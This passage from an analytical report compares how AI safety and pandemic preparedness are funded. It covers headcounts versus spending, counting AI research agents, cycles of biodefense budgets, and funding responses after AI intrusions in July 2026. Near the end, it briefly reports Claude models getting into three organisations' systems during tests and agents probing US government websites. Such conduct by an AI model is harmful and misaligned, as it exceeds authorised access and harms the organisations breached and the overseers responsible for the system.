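Counting people is also better than counting money when pay differs greatly between employers. If a researcher leaves a nonprofit that spends $175,000 a year on the job for a lab that spends $1 million, total spending on AI safety rises by $825,000 a year, but the number of researchers stays the same. The researcher may be more useful at the lab, with access to its models, but the higher salary isn't evidence of that.

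Money is the better measure where results depend mostly on equipment and supplies, because counting staff would leave out almost everything the budget pays for. The Strategic National Stockpile's $1 billion, for example, buys vaccines and drugs that would protect people even if very few officials managed them. The same is true of spare vaccine factories, satellites that detect missile launches and the chips in a data centre.

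A field's staff and funding can also grow at different rates. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical AI safety staff, which doubles their number in a little under four years. A reader thought the number of people building more capable AI was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of all AI researchers even as their field becomes less neglected. Donor funding has recently grown much faster than 21% a year, so some of the money must be paying for something other than new researchers, or is being held until they can be hired.

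### Counting AI agents

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which automated researchers (AI agents that carry out research themselves) mitigated ten alignment failures, cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. A count of people would include the staff who set up such an experiment and checked its results, but none of the work the agents did.

Adding the agents to the census would not solve this. If 12% of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents had worked on safety, matching safety's share of the compute for AI-led research, that would have been about 3,600 agents, more than three times the number of people in McAleese's census. Counting them would not mean that the field had quadrupled, because a company can run a thousand copies of an agent for just a few hours, and copies of the same model given the same task are likely to make similar mistakes.

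Human checking also limits how much extra agents can add. Suppose 50 agents propose 500 fixes a day, and five researchers can each check 20, or 100 in total. Doubling the agents would double the proposals, but the team could still check only 100 a day unless the researchers trusted the new agents to help with the checking. A sixth researcher would raise that to 120.

A headcount is also an imperfect measure, because people contribute unequally. In many fields a small minority publishes much of the research. One rule of thumb is that half the work comes from a number of people equal to the square root of the total, which would be 33 people out of 1,100. The rule is crude, and publications are a poor measure of progress, but it shows why losing a few senior researchers could matter more than gaining a hundred beginners.

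Staff and AI agents can both be measured in money, since a lab pays for both. A lab's safety spending already includes its agents' compute, so adding the agents as extra staff would count them twice. But the price of an agent's work changes quickly, as chip rental prices do, so a lab could run many more experiments without spending more on safety.

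## Pandemic budgets after each outbreak, and AI safety budgets after 2026

A single year's total can mislead when a field's funding rises and falls sharply, as pandemic funding often does. Governments approve large sums during an outbreak, and the money runs out once attention moves on, a pattern health officials call panic and neglect. In *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), the transcript of a CSIS event, the think tank's global health director, J. Stephen Morrison, described a "cycle of crisis followed by complacency and some level of amnesia". Whether biosecurity looks well funded or neglected therefore depends on which year an analyst chooses.

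### American biodefense since 2001

The clearest surge followed the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) puts US spending at $1.33 billion in fiscal 2001 and $4.97 billion a year later. Its totals include military programmes, unlike Sell and Watson's, which are civilian only. The table leaves out Project BioShield because Congress funded several years of it at once. The last figure in each column is a budget request.

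| Fiscal year | Civilian and military, $ billion | Civilian only, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2001 | 1.33 | |
| 2002 | 4.97 | |
| 2003 | 5.60 | |
| 2004 | 6.32 | |
| 2005 | 7.04 | |
| 2006 | 6.72 | 5.84 |
| 2007 | 6.22 | 5.49 |
| 2008 | 6.77 | 5.46 |
| 2009 | | 6.00 |
| 2010 | | 5.65 |
| 2011 | | 5.73 |
| 2012 | | 5.56 |
| 2013 | | 5.86 |
| 2014 | | 6.44 |

Spending never fell back to its old level. The wider total dropped 12% between 2005 and 2007 but was still almost five times the 2001 figure. Civilian spending then stayed between $5.5 billion and $6 billion until 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush’s FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* also describes funding as fairly steady from 2002, at $5–7 billion a year, but its figures come from an analyst at the Center for Arms Control, so it is not independent confirmation.

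Counting BioShield's $2.18 billion in 2009, the year Congress provided it, raises that year's civilian total to $8.18 billion, which looks like a response to a second panic. Spreading the money over the five years it was meant for keeps the total between $6.0 billion and $6.4 billion throughout.

The total held steady, but some programmes shrank. Prices rose by about 16% between 2006 and 2013, so the same budget bought roughly an eighth less. The 2014 request for state and local preparedness was 30% below the 2002 level, and the request for hospital preparedness was 46% below the 2006 level. Over the same eight years, the Pentagon's share of civilian biodefense doubled to $1.16 billion. Hospital grants have not recovered. They are $240 million in 2026, about half their 2006 level before adjusting for inflation.

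Public health laboratories went through something similar. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of laboratory networks in three countries, describes a "brief surge of laboratory spending" by American states and cities after 2001, when many laboratories hired staff and began offering services around the clock. The phrase "panic and neglect" therefore describes what happened to local services better than it describes the federal total.

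### After Ebola and COVID-19

Congress approved about $5.4 billion of emergency money for the West African Ebola epidemic in December 2014, nearly as much as a year of civilian biodefense spending. In 2016, the White House moved $589 million, most of it left over from Ebola, to fight the spread of Zika through the Americas. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, expected federal health security spending to fall by almost $800 million in fiscal 2017, to about $12.9 billion. Their total is larger than the biodefense figures because it also covers chemical, radiological and general emergencies.

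COVID-19 produced a far larger surge in spending. Congress approved around $4.6 trillion in relief, but nearly all of it went to households, businesses, treatment and other immediate needs, and much less to preparing for the next pandemic. ASPR's budget, for instance, has barely grown since 2023, despite the White House's large request for pandemic preparedness.

Almost all countries increased their domestic spending on health security during the pandemic, according to *Follow the money*, a 2024 study of global health security funding. Part of the increase arose because the study counted some kinds of care as health security that had previously been counted as general health spending. Amanda Glassman of the Inter-American Development Bank told the CSIS audience that public spending on health and borrowing for it both fell afterwards, as officials felt they had already spent a lot, mostly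 on vaccines. By December 2025 she saw signs that health was becoming a priority again.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the US health department tried to take back about $11.4 billion in COVID-era grants, mostly from state and local health departments, but courts blocked part of the cut. That summer the government closed the US Agency for International Development, which had accounted for 11% of the 2023 biodefense crosscut, and moved some of its programmes to the State Department. The World Health Organization (WHO), facing the loss of its largest donor, adopted a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed.

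Beth Cameron, a biosecurity specialist at the CSIS event, thought the United States was less prepared for a biological threat than at any time since before the 2001 attacks. Her view is hard to reconcile with the long rise in spending unless trained staff and working partnerships matter more than the total spent. She may be right that they do, because an agency can take years to build a team and lose it within months.

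Germany's cuts are smaller but deliberate. Health Policy Watch's *Germany Plans More Cuts to Global Health Funding* reports that the draft 2027 budget would cut flexible funds for pandemic preparedness by 15.3% while increasing total spending by 5.9%, driven by defence. Compulsory payments to WHO would rise slightly. The development ministry's budget would fall to €9.47 billion, 22% below its 2023 level, according to The Local's *Germany cuts development aid for the fifth time since 2023* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Germany to Halve Funding for Pandemic Hub Amid Global Health Pull-back* reports that Germany is also halving its support for a WHO centre in Berlin that analyses outbreak data, and that the centre has already reduced some activities.

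*The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, May 2026) concluded that a decade of investment had not kept up with the growing risk, and that development aid was falling to levels last seen in 2009. Its evidence includes how long poorer countries waited for vaccines: 17 months for COVID-19 and almost two years for mpox. The finding about investment compares spending with risk, so it could be true even if spending had risen every year. The board, which WHO and the World Bank created in 2018 to track preparedness, will close at the end of 2026 and wants governments to set up a permanent monitor.

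These cuts may last. ISGlobal (2026), a health institute in Barcelona, expects French aid to fall by about a third between 2023 and 2026, German aid by more than 36% and British aid by 45% from its recent peak. It calls this a redefinition of priorities rather than "a cyclical correction". If that is right, the next outbreak may not bring the old budgets back.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

Money has been slow to arrive for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, which is caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus. That month Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO official, called the agency's emergency contingency fund "dangerously low", according to Health Policy Watch's *Mandates or Markets?*. A month into the outbreak, responders had received less than 10% of what donors had pledged, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Death Toll in DRC and Uganda Passes 200*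 (2026). In mid-July WHO still had less than half the money it needed, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026).

The White House asked Congress in June for more than $1.4 billion for Ebola, over five times the $266 million the United States spent on the smaller Congolese outbreak of 2018 to 2020. Congressional aides expected resistance, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump seeks more than $1.4bn in Ebola funding from Congress*, partly because the administration had been refusing to spend foreign aid that Congress had approved. Appropriations overstate what a field receives when the government withholds money in this way.

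By 5 August the State Department had announced more than $512 million for the Ebola response, including $242 million that it "intends to provide", working with Congress (U.S. Department of State, *Ebola Response Update*, 2026). In mid-November WHO (2026) counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. In a joint statement, UN and African health bodies said that late pay for health workers was slowing the response and called for funding through 2027 (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026).

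Adding these sums to a 2026 biosecurity total could make the field look less neglected in a year when its permanent programmes were shrinking. Most of the money pays for treating patients, tracing contacts and screening travellers in this outbreak. Some of its effects will last longer, since the number of laboratories able to diagnose the disease has grown from two to more than two dozen, and over 17,000 community health workers have received training. But those laboratories will need money for staff and supplies after the outbreak ends.

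### What lasts after an outbreak

Some surges in funding have lasted. American biodefense spending settled at several times its 2001 level, and some organisations created after a crisis have survived for years. One is the vaccine funder CEPI, which grew out of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Germany's research ministry promised it €100 million through 2030, according to CEPI (2025), while the development ministry was cutting its budget.

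The Pandemic Fund is the most important funding program remaining from the response to COVID-19. Governments and other donors set it up in 2022 to help countries improve disease surveillance, laboratories and their health workforce. Its *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports $1.4 billion in grants, an average of a little under $500 million a year. It also reports that the grants brought in another $6.1 billion from international partners and $4 billion from the countries themselves. That additional $10.1 billion is weaker evidence of new money, since lenders and governments might have paid for some of the same projects anyway.

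Legislators also protect programmes that a president wants to cut. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018), the Trump administration proposed cutting health security by $1.25 billion in fiscal 2018, but Congress rejected many of the cuts and provided about $14.24 billion. The proposed cut was more than twice the total decrease since 2010, which suggests that much of the $800 million fall expected for 2017 never happened either. Counting proposed budgets as enacted ones therefore overstates the neglect.

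### Why the money fades

Emergency money usually has an end date. A health department can use it to buy equipment or hire people on short contracts, but needs a permanent budget line to keep the staff. When the grant expires, officials have to win the same money again without an outbreak to help their case. Relying on such funds is also risky because a new emergency can take them, as happened when money for the Ebola recovery went to Zika.

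Governments may also cut a programme because it has worked and the threat seems to have gone, according to *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity*, an account of discussions among specialists from the region. The participants found it almost impossible to measure success at preventing a major outbreak. A surveillance office that stops an outbreak early has only a few cases to show for it, unlike a hospital, which can report how many patients it treated.

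People who remember the last crisis leave, and their successors have other priorities. In 2017, Watson and Watson urged the incoming administration to put a permanent leader for health security in the White House, with staff in place before the next emergency. In 2018, officials instead merged the White House's global health security team into another office, and the following administration restored it in 2021. Each reorganisation can break up working relationships even if programme budgets don't change.

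Several development banks are working on one proposed remedy, "surge financing", which would let poorer countries borrow quickly to buy vaccines and treatments in the first weeks of a crisis instead of waiting for donors. A German official involved in the talks conceded that longer responses would still depend on grants. Surge financing could reduce deaths in an outbreak, but it would not pay for surveillance in the years between outbreaks.

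A group advising the G20 governments favours having every country spend at least 0.1–0.2% of GDP a year on pandemic preparedness. For the United States that would be about $30–60 billion, above the 80,000 Hours figure of $27 billion for biodefence in 2026. Glassman, a member of the group, would rather track results, since a country can meet a spending target and still respond badly. A minimum would at least make a fall in funding visible before the next outbreak.

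### A spike and a steady flow

Expected spending over the years when extra money would be in use is a better measure of neglectedness than last year's total. In a hypothetical example, Field P receives $1 billion in an ordinary year and $11 billion in an outbreak year, which comes once a decade. Field Q receives $2 billion every year.

| Invented spending, in $ billion | Field P | Field Q |
|---|---:|---:|
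| Ordinary year | 1 | 2 |
| Outbreak year | 11 | 2 |
| Ten-year total | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly average | 2 | 2 |

P looks twice as neglected as Q in an ordinary year, and Q looks more than five times as neglected as P in an outbreak year, but both receive the same amount over the decade. If the chance of an outbreak is 10% each year, expected spending on P in any future year is also $2 billion.

P's extra money still achieves only about a third as much as Q's, if progress in one year doesn't depend on spending in another. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of a year's budget produces about the same progress. Q's budget is one doubling above $1 billion in each of ten years, which makes ten doublings in total, while P's is about three and a half doublings above $1 billion in a single year.

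That condition affects which years to count. Training and surveillance have to continue every year, so a donor who plans to fund them in ordinary years should compare the grant with P's $1 billion. A vaccine design remains useful for much longer, so the ten-year total better shows how much others have already done.

AI safety funding has also had a spike. FTX's fund supplied $32 million of the $150 million that the 2023 tally counted for 2022, then collapsed. A forecast based on the 2022 total would at first have been about 27% too high, though other donors have since more than replaced the lost money. Because a bankruptcy caused the drop, it is weak evidence of how governments and companies respond to alarm.

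### The AI intrusions of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test. At the end of that month, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and shifted compute towards safety. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites.

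On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Companies that keep these promises will have to pay for them, but the accord doesn't give any public body more money. Anthropic's reassignment of engineers wasn't a reaction to what happened in July, because it began in April and was mostly over by early summer.

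Britain's October Budget increased government funding for AI safety, setting aside £160 million for AISI and the new unit that will deal with rogue AI agents. The timing and the unit's purpose suggest that the intrusions played a part, but they don't prove it, because the money belonged to a wider AI plan that also covered biosecurity and ordinary cyber defence. The amounts are one-off, so they could run out as emergency health funds do. But AISI is better protected than most programmes created in a panic, because the government had already planned its core funding until 2030.

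In the United States, no increase had become law by mid-November 2026. The president's request for more CAISI money and the House committee's vote to authorize it both came before the intrusions, and the stopgap law keeps the centre's funding at its old level. By contrast, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill less than four months after the September 11 attacks, as *Giants on Clay Feet* recounts. The anthrax letters had killed five people by then, while the AI intrusions were embarrassing and costly but killed nobody. Four months is also too short to conclude that Congress will never act.

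### AI companies and the end of alarm

AI safety budgets most resemble pandemic budgets when a company can easily withdraw the money, as OpenAI's managers could by moving chips back to model training at a quarterly review. Safety leaders also leave companies, just as experienced officials leave governments. Prevention is partly visible in AI because a monitoring system can count the actions it blocks, but nobody can count the disasters that would have followed.

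The analogy between pandemic and AI safety budgets fails on revenue. Vaccine makers earn the most from a disease when people are afraid of it, so private spending on pandemics tends to rise and fall with public attention. AI companies' revenue can grow every year, even between incidents. If a lab keeps safety at the same share of a growing budget, its safety spending will rise even when politicians have lost interest. Customers also have a continuing reason to demand agents that don't break into other people's systems.

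The same revenue gives companies a reason to end a pause early, because a rival that keeps training can take their customers. AI models also become more capable in years without a major incident, and the companies that pay for safety are the ones improving them. In contrast, cutting a health ministry's budget doesn't make a virus more dangerous, though it may let an outbreak spread further. A fall in AI revenue or investment could also reduce safety spending while the models were still dangerous.

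An estimate of expected AI safety spending should therefore treat each response to what happened in July separately. The compute that OpenAI moved for a few weeks counts only for those weeks. Its monitoring of agents is closer to a steady expense, because the cost continues for as long as the agents run and grows as customers use them more. Once the British government says how many years its money covers, the estimate should spread the money over those years.
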